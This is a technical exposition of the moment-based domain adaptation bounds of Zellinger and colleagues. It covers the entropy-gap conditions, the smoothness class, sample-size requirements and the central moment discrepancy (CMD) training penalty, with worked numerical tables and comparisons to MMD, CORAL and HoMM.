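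The condition is therefore demanding. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the term $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ reaches 1 and the bound on the risk is vacuous. Keeping that term to five percentage points requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.00125 nats. Adding moments helps, because each new moment shrinks the set of densities over which $p^*$ maximises the entropy. If the list contains all mixed moments up to order $m$, then $h(p^*)$ falls to $h(p)$ as $m$ grows.

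### The cost of leaving out mixed moments

The full theorem of Zellinger and colleagues, however, leaves out mixed moments, which are numerous, and uses only moments of single coordinates. This keeps the list short, but it also changes $p^*$. Each $\phi_j$ now depends on one coordinate, so the exponent is a sum of single-coordinate functions, and its exponential is a product of such functions. The coordinates are therefore independent under $p^*$, even if they are dependent under $p$.

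Let $p_i$ be the density of coordinate $i$ alone under $p$, and $p_i^*$ the maximum-entropy density for its moments. The entropy of a product density is the sum of the entropies of its factors, so

$$h(p^*)-h(p)=\sum_{i=1}^N\big(h(p_i^*)-h(p_i)\big)+\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N h(p_i)-h(p)\Big).$$

The sum of one-coordinate gaps shrinks as the moment order rises. The last bracket is the total correlation, which equals the divergence of $p$ from the product of the $p_i$ and measures all dependence between the coordinates. No moment of a single coordinate affects it. Zellinger and colleagues remark that, for any density that meets their smoothness conditions, a high enough moment order brings the gap below any chosen level. This is correct for mixed moments, but for moments of single coordinates it holds only if the coordinates are independent.

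How much dependence can the bound tolerate? A calculation for two coordinates gives an idea. Draw two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ and replace each by its own cumulative probability. Both coordinates are then uniform on $[0,1]$, and their joint distribution is known as a Gaussian copula. The maximum-entropy density for any list of single-coordinate moments is the uniform density on the square, so the whole gap is total correlation, which for two variables is the same as mutual information. As Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, explain, mutual information does not change under one-to-one maps of each variable, and for uniform marginals it is minus the joint entropy. We can therefore compute it from the original normal variables:

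$$\varepsilon=-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2).$$

To see how tight the bound is, let the source have correlation $\rho$ and the target $-\rho$. All moments of single coordinates agree. The source density exceeds the target density wherever both coordinates lie on the same side of 1/2, and the total variation distance is $\tfrac2\pi\arcsin\rho$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Entropy gap $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ | Limit on the change in risk, $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ | True total variation distance between $\rho$ and $-\rho$ |
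|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.830 | 2.58 | 1.29 | 0.71 |

At correlation 0.5, the bound allows the risk to rise by 54 percentage points, and it can actually rise by 33. For example, suppose the correct label is 1 when both coordinates lie on the same side of 1/2. A classifier that always outputs 1 is then wrong on a third of the source inputs and two thirds of the target inputs. In the review example, this would correspond to two words that tend to appear together in book reviews and apart in kitchen reviews, though each word is equally common in both departments.

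Weak dependence also adds up across features. If 200 features form 100 independent pairs, each with correlation 0.1, the gaps of the pairs sum to 0.50, which is enough to make the risk bound vacuous. This is mostly because the distributions really do differ, not because the inequalities are loose, since the total variation distance between the versions with correlations 0.1 and $-0.1$ is about 0.7.

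Adding one mixed moment for each pair of features would remove most of the gap. For a correlation as weak as 0.1, adding the mean of $x_1x_2$ removes about nine tenths of it. But without knowing in advance which features are dependent, one has to include every pair, and dependence among three or more features requires higher mixed moments. Zellinger and colleagues defend their shorter list by arguing that it works well in practice and that many learning algorithms produce features with "loosely coupled marginals". Their condition is therefore plausible for features computed by a suitably trained network, but much less so for raw word frequencies or pixels.

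### Estimating the gap from data

Since $\varepsilon$ does not involve labels, it could in principle be measured on unlabelled inputs. It is easy to compute $h(p^*)$ by estimating the moments and minimising $G$, but $h(p)$ is hard to estimate.

Çadırcı and Singull estimate this kind of gap, for a fixed mean and covariance matrix, to test whether data are normal. They subtract a nearest-neighbour estimate of $h(p)$ from the entropy of the fitted normal density. An input whose nearest neighbours are far away lies where the density is low, so the distance to its $k$-th neighbour gives a local estimate of the density. The estimate of $h(p)$ is the average over the sample of minus the logarithm of these local values. Çadırcı and Singull state that the estimated gap converges to the true one if the density is bounded and almost everywhere continuous and its tails are light enough.

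Without assumptions of this sort, we can show from data that the gap is large but can never certify that it is small. To show that it is large, we need an upper limit on $h(p)$, and any density $g$ gives one, because $h(p)\le-\int p\log g$. We can fit $g to half of the inputs and average $-\log g$ over the other half. A simple version transforms each feature to a standard normal distribution and computes the correlation matrix $R$ of the transformed features. The total correlation is then at least $-\tfrac12\log\det R$, with equality for a Gaussian copula. The held-out half is needed because, with 100 independent features and 5,000 inputs, estimating $R$ and the gap from the same inputs gives a spurious gap of about 0.5, which is where the bound becomes empty.

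To certify that the gap is small, we need a lower bound on $h(p)$. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that for discrete variables no lower bound that is valid for all distributions can be much larger than $2\log n$, where $n$ is the sample size. Their argument uses the birthday paradox, and it also implies that a procedure that is valid for every density can hardly ever report a finite lower bound. We can draw a billion points from $p$ and replace $p$ by a density concentrated on a tiny cube around each point. A sample of 5,000 inputs from the new density has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of containing two from the same cube, and otherwise it looks like a sample from $p$. But if the cubes fill a fraction $v$ of the unit cube, the new density has entropy $\log v$, which we can make as low as we like by shrinking the cubes.

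Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry for other properties of a density. For example, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that a distribution has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three.

Assumptions about smoothness exclude such spikes, but in high dimensions they still leave a slow rate of convergence. Han, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal rates of entropy estimation over Lipschitz balls*, determined the best possible error for densities on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions with smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives that are under control) up to 2. It is of order

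$$(n\log n)^{-s/(s+d)}+n^{-1/2}.$$

With $s=2$, halving this error takes about 64 times as many inputs for 10 features and $2^{51}$ times as many for 100. If the density is bounded away from zero, the rate improves to $n^{-4s/(4s+d)}+n^{-1/2}$, and the factors drop to about 5 and 12,000. A lower bound in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) has the same exponent for densities with bounded second derivatives, so a better estimator would not improve it. A smoother joint density would help, but Zellinger and colleagues' conditions on derivatives apply only to the densities of single coordinates.

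These rates are for the worst density in each class, and estimation may be easier on real data. Ho, Park and Oh (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Joint Entropy via Partitioned Sample-Spacing*, divide the space into cells and estimate the density within each from the gaps between neighbouring values. They report good results in 10 to 40 dimensions, where nearest-neighbour estimates deteriorate, and name total correlation as one application. Foresti and colleagues compared several families of mutual-information estimators and found that none was best in every case. They also note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information.

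Neural estimators can handle higher dimensions if a few hidden variables account for the dependence. According to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), reliable estimates in high dimensions depend on such low-dimensional structure, and may be infeasible at any accessible sample size without it. But many features driven by a few hidden variables are usually strongly dependent, so where estimation works best, the gap for single-coordinate moments is likely to be too large for the bound to be useful. A careful estimate of $\varepsilon$ seems feasible for a handful of nearly independent features, but for hundreds of features $\varepsilon$ is in practice an assumption.

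### Convergence without a rate

The other term in the bound, $\sqrt{2D(p^*\|q^*)}$, depends only on the moments. Zellinger and colleagues prove that it vanishes as the moments converge. Because the matrix of second derivatives of $G$ is positive definite, the implicit function theorem applies, and the parameters $\lambda$ depend continuously on the moments. The divergence between two members of the family is in turn a continuous function of their parameters and moments. So if $p_1,p_2,\dots$ and $p_\infty$ all have an entropy gap of at most $\varepsilon$, and the moments of $p_n$ converge to those of $p_\infty$, then

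$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\|p_n-p_\infty\|_{L^1}\le\sqrt{8\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon=0$, convergence of the moments implies convergence in L1 distance, which was false for general densities.

The lemma gives no rate, so it does not establish how close the moments must be before the L1 distance is within, say, 0.1 of its limit. Zellinger and colleagues illustrate this with two normal densities truncated to $[0,1]$, with equal variances and different means. Both are maximum-entropy densities for their first two moments, so $\varepsilon=0$. If the means are 0.50 and 0.51, the first moments differ by 0.01 and the second moments by 0.0101, whatever the standard deviation. But the L1 distance is 0.16 when the standard deviation is 0.05, 0.77 when it is 0.01, and 2 to several decimal places when it is 0.001. To get a useful bound on the L1 distance from a given difference between moments, one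 must also restrict how sharply the densities can peak.

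## The smoothness condition and the full bound

The two truncated normal densities with means 0.50 and 0.51 barely overlap when their standard deviation is 0.001. Their logarithms range from about 6 at the peak to about −125,000 at the ends of the interval. Zellinger and colleagues exclude such densities by limiting the size and roughness of $\log p$. This gives them a bound with explicit constants, first for exact moments and then for moments estimated from samples.

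### The class of densities

The moments are now averages of Legendre polynomials in single coordinates, again scaled to variance 1 under the uniform density and uncorrelated with one another. The first two are

$$\eta_1(x)=\sqrt3\,(2x-1),\qquad \eta_2(x)=\sqrt5\,(6x^2-6x+1).$$

The vector $\mu_p$ holds the averages of $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$ for each of the $N$ features, so it has $mN$ entries. The scaling affects all the numbers below. For example, if the means of a feature differ by 0.01, the averages of $\eta_1$ differ by 0.035.

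Let $p_i$ again be the density of feature $i$ alone. For a moment order $m\ge2$ and an entropy gap $\varepsilon$, a smooth high-entropy density satisfies

$$h(p^*)-h(p)\le\varepsilon,\qquad |\log p(x)|\le\frac{3m-6}{2}\ \text{ for all }x,\qquad \Big(\int_0^1\Big|\frac{d^m}{dx^m}\log p_i(x)\Big|^2dx\Big)^{1/2}\le 5^{\,m-4}\ \text{ for all }i.$$

The limit on $|\log p|$ bounds the density above and keeps it away from zero. At $m=5$ the limit is 4.5, so the density must stay between 0.011 and 90. Truncated normals with means 0.50 and 0.51 meet this limit if their standard deviation is at least about 0.155. Their log densities are quadratic, so the third and higher derivatives are zero and the derivative condition holds too.

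The formula $(3m-6)/2$ gives a limit of 0 at $m=2$, so the class contains only the uniform density. The proof does not require a limit this strict, since its inequalities would still hold at $m=2$ with $|\log p|$ up to 1.59.

The limit also becomes stricter as the number of features grows, because the log-densities of independent features add up. With 100 independent, identically distributed features and $m=5$, each $\log p_i$ must stay within ±0.045, so the density of every feature must be within about 5 per cent of uniform. However, the proof uses the limit only for the one-feature densities $p_i$, so imposing it on them alone would give the same theorem for a much larger class of distributions.

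### From moments to L1 distance

The entropy-gap bound contains the term $\sqrt{2D(p^*\|q^*)}$, which the proof has to limit in terms of the moments. Features are independent under $p^*$ and $q^*$, so the logarithm of $p^*/q^*$ is a sum over features, and

$$D(p^*\|q^*)=\sum_{i=1}^N D(p_i^*\|q_i^*).$$

This reduces the problem to one feature at a time. (*Fast adaptive estimation of log-additive exponential models in Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2016) similarly works with densities whose logarithm is a sum over coordinates.)

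For a single feature, the main tool comes from Barron and Sheu's *Approximation of Density Functions by Sequences of Exponential Families* (1991). They estimated a density on an interval by fitting larger and larger exponential families, with polynomials, splines or trigonometric series in the exponent. They needed to know how much the fitted density changes when the moments change slightly, which is also the question here.

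A small change $\Delta\mu$ in the moments changes the parameters by about $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the polynomials $\eta_j$ under $p_i^*$. The resulting divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta\mu^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. The divergence can be large only if some combination of the polynomials has small variance, as happens when the density concentrates in a narrow peak. If $p_i^*$ is at least $1/b$ everywhere, the variance of any combination is at least $1/b$ times its variance under the uniform density, so the divergence is at most about $\tfrac b2\|\Delta\mu\|_2^2$.

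This approximation holds only for small changes, since the density may drop below $1/b$ along the way. A polynomial of degree $m$ on $[0,1]$ can be at most $m+1$ times as large as the root of its mean square, so a change in the parameters has a limited effect on the log-density. The lemma of Barron and Sheu makes this precise. Let $b=e^{\|\log p_i^*\|_\infty}$, where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. If

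$$\|\mu_{p_i}-\mu_{q_i}\|_2\le\frac{1}{4(m+1)\,e\,b},$$

then the logarithms of $p_i^*$ and $q_i^*$ differ by at most 1, and

$$D(p_i^*\|q_i^*)\le 2e\,b\,\|\mu_{p_i}-\mu_{q_i}\|_2^2.$$

It remains to limit $b$. The class restricts $\log p_i$, but the lemma involves $\log p_i^*$, so the two must be close. Here the derivative condition comes in. A function with a small $m$-th derivative is close to a polynomial of degree $m$, and $\log p_i^*$ is exactly such a polynomial. Let $\gamma$ be the largest error of the polynomial approximation to $\log p_i$, and $\xi$ the root of its mean square under $p_i$. Another result of Barron and Sheu gives

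$$\|\log p_i-\log p_i^*\|_\infty\le 2\gamma+4e^{4\gamma+1}(m+1)e^{c/2}\,\xi,$$

provided that the last term is at most 1. Here $c$ is the limit on $|\log p_i|$.

An estimate of Dennis Cox for Legendre series limits both errors. If $c_m$ is the limit on the $m$-th derivative, then

$$\gamma\le\frac{e^m c_m}{\sqrt{m-1}\,(2m)^{m-1}2^m},\qquad \xi^2\le\frac{e^{c}\,c_m^2}{4^m(2m+1)!}.$$

The factorial makes these errors tiny. At $m=5$, $\gamma$ is at most 0.0012 and $\xi$ at most 0.00023. Zellinger and colleagues show by induction that for every $m$ the limits in their definition keep $2\gamma$ below 1/2 and the other term below 1. So $|\log p_i^*|$ is at most $(3m-6)/2+3/2$, and the factor $2eb$ in the lemma is at most

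$$C=2e^{(3m-1)/2}.$$

Adding up the features and replacing Euclidean norms by sums of absolute values gives their first theorem. For two smooth high-entropy densities $p$ and $q$,

$$\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|_1\le\frac{1}{2C(m+1)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\|p-q\|_{L^1}\le\sqrt{2C}\,\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|_1+\sqrt{8\varepsilon}.$$

Unlike the convergence result for high-entropy densities, this theorem gives a rate. The part of its bound on the L1 distance that depends on the moments shrinks in proportion to the difference between them. The target risk is at most the sum of the source risk, $\lambda^*$, and half the L1 distance, so the theorem also bounds the target risk.

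### A condition for entry

The moment difference therefore appears twice, in the condition and in the bound. The table shows what this means for the usual moment orders.

| Moment order $m$ | $C$ | $\sqrt{2C}$ | Largest admissible moment difference | Moment term at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 109 | 14.8 | 0.0011 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 489 | 31.3 | 0.00020 | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 2,193 | 66.2 | 0.000038 | 0.0025 |

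Wherever the theorem applies, its moment term is at most $1/(\sqrt{2C}(m+1))$, which is 0.0025 at $m=5$. This is negligible next to the entropy term, which is 0.2 for a gap of only 0.005. The two densities' moments must therefore be close enough for the theorem to apply, but bringing them closer than that hardly improves the guarantee.

Few pairs of distributions satisfy the condition. The truncated normals with standard deviation 0.155 and means 0.50 and 0.51 have an L1 distance of only 0.05, but their Legendre moments up to order 5 differ by about 0.1 in total, nearly 3,000 times the limit. To satisfy the condition, their means could differ by at most about 0.000004. The L1 distance would then be about 0.00002, and the theorem's bound would be 0.0025.

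The entry condition is unnecessary when both densities belong to the class. Barron and Sheu needed it because they controlled only one of the two densities. The other had to match moments from a sample, and they had to prove that it exists. In the first theorem of Zellinger and colleagues, the logarithms of both $p_i^*$ and $q_i^*$ are at most $B=(3m-3)/2$ in absolute value.

To use this, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the parameter vectors of $p_i^*$ and $q_i^*$. If we add the divergences in both directions, the normalising constants cancel:

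$$D(p_i^*\|q_i^*)+D(q_i^*\|p_i^*)=\Delta\cdot(\mu_{p_i}-\mu_{q_i}).$$

The right-hand side also equals the average variance of $\Delta\cdot\eta$ under the family members on the straight line between the two parameter vectors. Each such member is a weighted geometric mean of $p_i^*$ and $q_i^*$, scaled up to integrate to 1, so it is at least $e^{-B}$ everywhere. The variance is therefore at least $e^{-B}\|\Delta\|_2^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\|\Delta\|_2\,\|\mu_{p_i}-\mu_{q_i}\|_2$, so $\|\Delta\|_2$ is at most $e^B\|\mu_{p_i}-\mu_{q_i}\|_2$. The two divergences then sum to at most $e^B\|\mu_{p_i}-\mu_{q_i}\|_2^2$.

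Summing over the features and applying Pinsker's inequality in both directions gives

$$\|p-q\|_{L^1}\le e^{(3m-3)/4}\,\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|_2+\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$$

for every pair in the class, however far apart their moments are. The factor is 4.5 at $m=3$, 9.5 at $m=4$ and 20 at $m=5$, less than a third of $\sqrt{2C}$. The Euclidean norm is also smaller than the sum of absolute differences, by up to a factor of $\sqrt{mN}$.

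This version does cover the two truncated normals with standard deviation 0.155, but it only bounds their L1 distance by 1.2. The true distance is 0.05, so the constant is still far too large for this pair. The constant is large because it has to cover densities that fall as low as 0.011, and moments only weakly constrain a density where it is that small.

### The price of more moments

Raising $m$ by one multiplies $C$ by $e^{3/2}$, or about 4.5, and divides the admissible moment difference by slightly more than that. In return, the limit on $|\log p|$ rises by 1.5. A density must stay between 0.22 and 4.5 at $m=3$, and between 0.011 and 90 at $m=5$.

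The growth of $C$ comes from this wider range and not from the extra moments themselves. Zellinger and colleagues also give a finer formula,

$$C=2\exp\!\big(1+c+2\gamma+4e^{4\gamma+1}(m+1)e^{c/2}\xi\big),$$

which uses the actual limits on $\log p$ and its derivatives. If $c$ stays fixed while $m$ and the number of controlled derivatives grow, the two approximation errors vanish and $C$ tends to $2e^{1+c}$. For $c=1.5$ that is 24, compared with the 109 in the table. The finer formula helps at low orders too. At $m=5$, with the limits from the definition, it gives 568 instead of 2,193.

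Zellinger and colleagues write that the class becomes richer as $m$ increases. This is true of the limit on $|\log p|$ but not always of the derivative condition. Suppose the logarithm of a density on $[0,1]$ is $0.001\sin(2\pi x)$ plus a constant, so the density differs from uniform by about a tenth of a per cent. The root mean square of the logarithm's third derivative is 0.18, below the limit of 0.2. For the fifth derivative it is 6.9, above the limit of 5. This density belongs to the class at $m=3$, given an $\varepsilon$ of a millionth, but not at $m=5$. Each derivative of $\sin(2\pi x)$ is about 6.3 times as large as the previous one, while the limit grows only by a factor of 5.

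Within this class, the entropy gap is already so small that raising $m$ would barely reduce it. *Density Estimation on Compact Manifolds under Intrinsic Spectral Block Variation* (2026) states a standard inequality for log-densities with mean zero. The divergence between two such densities is at most half the squared L2 distance between their logarithms, times an upper limit on the densities along the path between them. We apply this to $p_i$ and the family member whose exponent is the Legendre approximation of $\log p_i$. Since $p_i^*$ is the family member closest to $p_i$, its divergence from $p_i$ is no larger than that member's.

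For a single feature, the smoothness conditions and Cox's estimate already limit the entropy gap to at most $2.8\cdot10^{-7}$ at $m=3$ and $2.8\cdot10^{-8}$ at $m=5$, which gives $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ values of 0.0015 and 0.0005. For several features, nearly all of $\varepsilon$ is total correlation, so raising $m$ within this class mainly admits densities with a wider range.

### Finite samples

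In practice, only the sample averages $\hat\mu_p$ and $\hat\mu_q$ are available. Let $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ be the maximum-entropy densities with these sample moments. The proof now goes from $p$ to $q$ through $p^*$, $\hat p$, $\hat q$ and $q^*$, in that order. If the sample is too small, $\hat p$ may not exist. With a single input, for example, it does not exist, because no density has the moments of a single point. The second theorem therefore requires a minimum sample size as well as close sample moments.

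Let $k$ be the size of each sample and $d$ the VC dimension of the class of classifiers. The theorem requires

$$k\ge\frac{4C^2(m+1)^2m}{\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\hat\mu_p-\hat\mu_q\|_1\le\frac{1}{2(m+1)\,e\,C}.$$

Under these conditions, every classifier $f$ in the class satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\begin{aligned}E_q|f-l_q|\le{}&\frac1k\sum_{x\in X_p}|f(x)-l_p(x)|+\sqrt{\frac4k\Big(d\log\frac{2ek}{d}+\log\frac4\delta\Big)}+\lambda^*\\&+\sqrt{2eC}\,\|\hat\mu_p-\hat\mu_q\|_1+\sqrt{\frac{8CNm}{k\delta}}+\sqrt{8\varepsilon},\end{aligned}$$

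where $X_p$ is the source sample.

The first line contains the training error, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis margin for generalising from $k$ labelled inputs, and the joint error. In the second line, the moment term has an extra factor of $\sqrt e$ because $\log\hat p$ may differ from $\log p^*$ by up to 1. The term with $Nm/(k\delta)$ accounts for the errors in the sample moments of both distributions, and $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ is the familiar entropy term.

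With $\delta=0.2$, the minimum sample size is about 11 million at $m=3$, 480 million at $m=4$ and 17 billion at $m=5$. The formula for this minimum contains $C^2$, so each additional moment order multiplies it by at least 20.

The confidence level also has an unusually large effect because the moment sampling term grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$, while the Vapnik-Chervonenkis margin depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. That growth comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the expected squared error of the sample moments. Raising the confidence from 80 to 99 per cent multiplies the sampling term by 4.5 and the minimum sample size by 20. The Legendre polynomials are bounded on $[0,1]$, so an inequality like Hoeffding's could replace the factor $1/\delta$ with a logarithm.

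For fixed $m$ and $\delta$, and $d$ at least as large as $N$, the moment sampling term shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$, while the Vapnik-Chervonenkis margin has an additional logarithm of $k/d$ under the root. As Zellinger and colleagues note, estimating the moments therefore does not worsen the rate at which the bound improves with more data. This conclusion does not extend to the constants.

### The worked case

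Zellinger and colleagues evaluate the bound for a network trained to match the moments of its features. They take five features, $m=5$, a classifier with VC dimension 6 and a probability of 0.8. They allow $|\log p|$ up to 5 and fifth derivatives up to 10, somewhat more than the definition does. With these values, the finer formula gives a $C$ of about 1,314.

The theorem then requires at least 6.3 billion examples per sample and a moment difference of at most $2.3\cdot10^{-5}$. By their calculation, a central moment discrepancy (CMD) of at most $6.7\cdot10^{-12}$ is enough to satisfy the moment condition. The CMD measures the distance between two samples by summing the differences between their means and between their higher central moments, order by order.

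| Term | Value with 6.3 billion examples per sample |
|---|---|
| Vapnik-Chervonenkis margin | 0.0003 |
| Errors in the sample moments | 0.0144 |
| Difference between the sample moments | at most 0.002 |
| Entropy term | $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ |
| Joint error | $\lambda^*$ |

The first two terms sum to the 0.0148 that Zellinger and colleagues report, apart from rounding. If a data set met the conditions, the target risk would exceed the training error by less than two percentage points, not counting $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda^*$. But 6.3 billion is almost four million times the 1,600 labelled reviews per product that Ben-David and colleagues used in their experiments. The limit on the CMD is also far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, which is about $6\cdot10^{-8}$ for numbers near 1.

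Even samples from identical distributions would fail the test. Suppose the source and the target are both uniform and each sample has 6.3 billion inputs. The two averages of any one Legendre polynomial then differ by chance, with a standard deviation of $1.8\cdot10^{-5}$. For 25 polynomials, the absolute differences add up to about $3.6\cdot10^{-4}$, which is 15 times the limit. Bringing the typical sum down to the limit would take about 1.5 trillion inputs per sample.

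A network trained to minimise the CMD on these same samples might get below it, but the theorem's probability statement would not cover that case, because the theorem assumes the features are fixed before the samples are drawn.

The calculation also has two gaps. The proof needs 11 events to hold together, one for the classifier's margin and one for each of the five features in each of the two samples. Each may fail with probability $\delta$, but the proof does not add up these probabilities. With $\delta=0.2$ they sum to more than 1, so the stated probability of 0.8 does not follow. Allowing each event a failure probability of $0.2/11$ fixes this but raises the minimum sample size to about 70 billion. The conversion to the CMD also leaves out a factor of $\sqrt N$, and including it lowers the limit to $3.0\cdot10^{-12}$.

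Other steps are wasteful:

- **Sample size.** The lemma behind the theorem has an additional factor of $e^{-c}$ in its condition on $k$. Keeping it would reduce the 6.3 billion to 42 million, although sample moments would then be even less likely to meet the moment condition.
- **Norm.** The proof needs close moments only for each feature separately, in the Euclidean norm. With this weaker condition, and ten times as many inputs, two samples from the uniform density would usually pass.
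- **CMD.** The conversion multiplies the CMD by about 3.5 million. Expanding each Legendre polynomial around the feature's mean requires a factor of only about 5,200 for five features, which raises the limit to $4.5\cdot10^{-9}$.

The inequality without an entry condition avoids most of these difficulties. It compares $p^*$ directly with $q^*$, so $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ need not exist and there is no minimum sample size. In the worked case, its factor is about 15.5 instead of 84.6. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to functions of many independent inputs, bounds the error of the whole vector of sample moments, and this bound depends only logarithmically on $\delta$.

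If both samples come from the uniform density, about 220 million inputs in each are then enough to keep the moment terms to five percentage points of risk, with probability 0.8. That is still a lot for five features, but some data sets are that big. The entropy term would then be the greater obstacle, adding another 14 percentage points if the five features included two separate pairs with a correlation of just 0.1 each.

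## Training networks so that the moments of their features match

The bounds so far concern two fixed densities, whose moments must already be close. A neural network computes its own features from the input, so engineers can train it to produce features whose moments agree between source and target.

Such a network has two parts. A feature map $g$ turns an input, such as the word frequencies of a review, into $s$ numbers, and a classifier $f$ turns these numbers into a label. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise

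$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in X_p}L\big(f(g(x)),\,l(x)\big)+\lambda\, d\big(g(X_p),g(X_q)\big).$$

The first term is the average loss on the labelled source sample $X_p$. The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a distance $d$ between the features of the source sample and those of the target sample $X_q$, and can be computed without target labels.

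Zellinger and colleagues proposed the CMD as the distance. For features between 0 and 1 it is

$$\mathrm{CMD}_m=\|\hat\mu_p-\hat\mu_q\|_2+\sum_{j=2}^{m}\|\hat c_{j,p}-\hat c_{j,q}\|_2 .$$

Here $\hat\mu_p$ is the vector of feature means in the source sample, and $\hat c_{j,p}$ lists, for each feature, the average $j$-th power of its deviation from its mean. Mixed moments are left out to save computation. The terms get smaller as the order increases. Zellinger and colleagues bound the order-2 term by $0.55\sqrt s$ and the order-5 term by $0.17\sqrt s$.

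### One training step

At each step, the algorithm in Zellinger's thesis draws a random batch from each sample and computes their features. It evaluates the loss on the source batch and the CMD between the two batches, computes the gradient of their weighted sum, and moves the network's weights a short way in the opposite direction. The CMD depends only on the feature map, so only the loss affects the gradient for the classifier's weights.

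The review example shows what the penalty does. Let feature $i$ be $h_i=\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, whose slope is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. The difference between the feature's two means changes with the weight on word $j$ at the rate

$$E_p[h_i(1-h_i)\,x_j]-E_q[h_i(1-h_i)\,x_j].$$

Suppose the feature is higher on average for book reviews than for kitchen reviews. For the word "plot", which occurs mostly in book reviews, the rate is positive, so the step lowers the feature's weight on that word. For "lid", which occurs mostly in kitchen reviews, the rate is negative and the weight rises. The weight on "excellent" hardly changes because the word is about equally common in both departments. The penalty makes the features depend less on words that reveal the department, while the loss keeps them dependent on words that predict the verdict.

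### Why central moments

Training could also match raw moments, the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on. But a small shift of the mean changes all of them, so summing the differences in these moments counts the same shift once per order. Zellinger calls this mean over-penalisation.

His example starts from a U-shaped source density, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.4, rescaled to the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. One possible target is the source shifted right by 0.02. The other is a normal density with the same mean as the source, 0.5, and a standard deviation of 0.27, which peaks where the source is lowest. The table gives each target's differences from the source.

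| Order | Raw moment, normal | Raw moment, shifted copy | CMD term, normal | CMD term, shifted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.0160 | 0.0204 | 0.0160 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0240 | 0.0209 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0193 | 0.0215 | 0.0047 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.0592 | 0.0828 | 0.0207 | 0.0200 |

The normal density is the closer match in raw moments, but the shifted copy is closer under the CMD. The copy is also closer in total variation distance, at about 0.26 compared with 0.41 for the normal density. However, the CMD ranks the copy as closer only by a small margin. The normal density would be closer under the CMD if it used moments only up to order 3, or if it used moments up to order 4 and the shift were 0.021.

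### What related methods match

Several other penalties fit into the same training objective. The simplest compares only the means of the features. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares their covariance matrices. *HoMM* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2020) introduced higher-order moment matching, which compares the averages of all products of $p$ features for a single chosen order $p$.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function $\kappa(x,y)$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\beta\|x-y\|^2}$. Expanding this kernel in a power series shows that the MMD is a weighted comparison of all moments, including mixed ones, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weights fall off. The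 MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal, but a small MMD doesn't guarantee a small L1 distance. For large $m$, the alternating densities $1+s$ and $1-s$ have a tiny MMD even though they do not overlap.

| Method | Moments compared | Numbers compared for 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | Order 1 | 100 |
| CORAL | Variances and covariances | 5,050 |
| CMD, $m=5$ | Means and central moments of single features | 500 |
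| HoMM, $p=3$ | All products of three features | 171,700 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | All orders, weighted | One kernel value per pair of inputs |

The time needed to compute the CMD grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the time for the MMD grows with the square of that number. For 2,000 inputs from each side, the MMD takes about 12 million kernel values. The computation for HoMM grows with the number of features raised to the power $p$. Chen, Fu and colleagues reduce it by splitting the features into groups or comparing a random selection of products, and report that 1,000 products are enough for competitive results.

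Each method misses some differences between distributions. The CMD ignores correlations between features. CORAL detects differences in these correlations but ignores differences in the means. HoMM at order 3 cannot distinguish two distributions that are both symmetric about zero, even if one is ten times as wide as the other, because all their third-order moments are zero.

Multi-source moment matching extends the idea to several labelled sources. It compares first and second moments between each source and the target and between each pair of sources, so three sources and one target give six pairs to compare.

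The CMD assumes bounded features, which rules out common activation functions such as the rectified linear unit, $\max(0,t)$, unless one clips or normalises the output. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *DWMD*, proposed a distance for unbounded features. It passes each raw-moment difference through a function that levels off at 1, and gives more weight to features whose means differ more. They state that the distance is zero only for equal distributions, but this is inconsistent with their weighting. A feature's weight tends to zero as the difference between its means does, so a feature with equal means and very different variances contributes nothing.

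### The first experiments

The thesis's main test uses the Amazon reviews from four departments, which give twelve pairs of source and target. Each review is a vector of 5,000 word and word-pair features. The network has one hidden layer of 50 nodes and trains on 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. Zellinger fixed $\lambda=1$ and $m=5$ for the CMD throughout.

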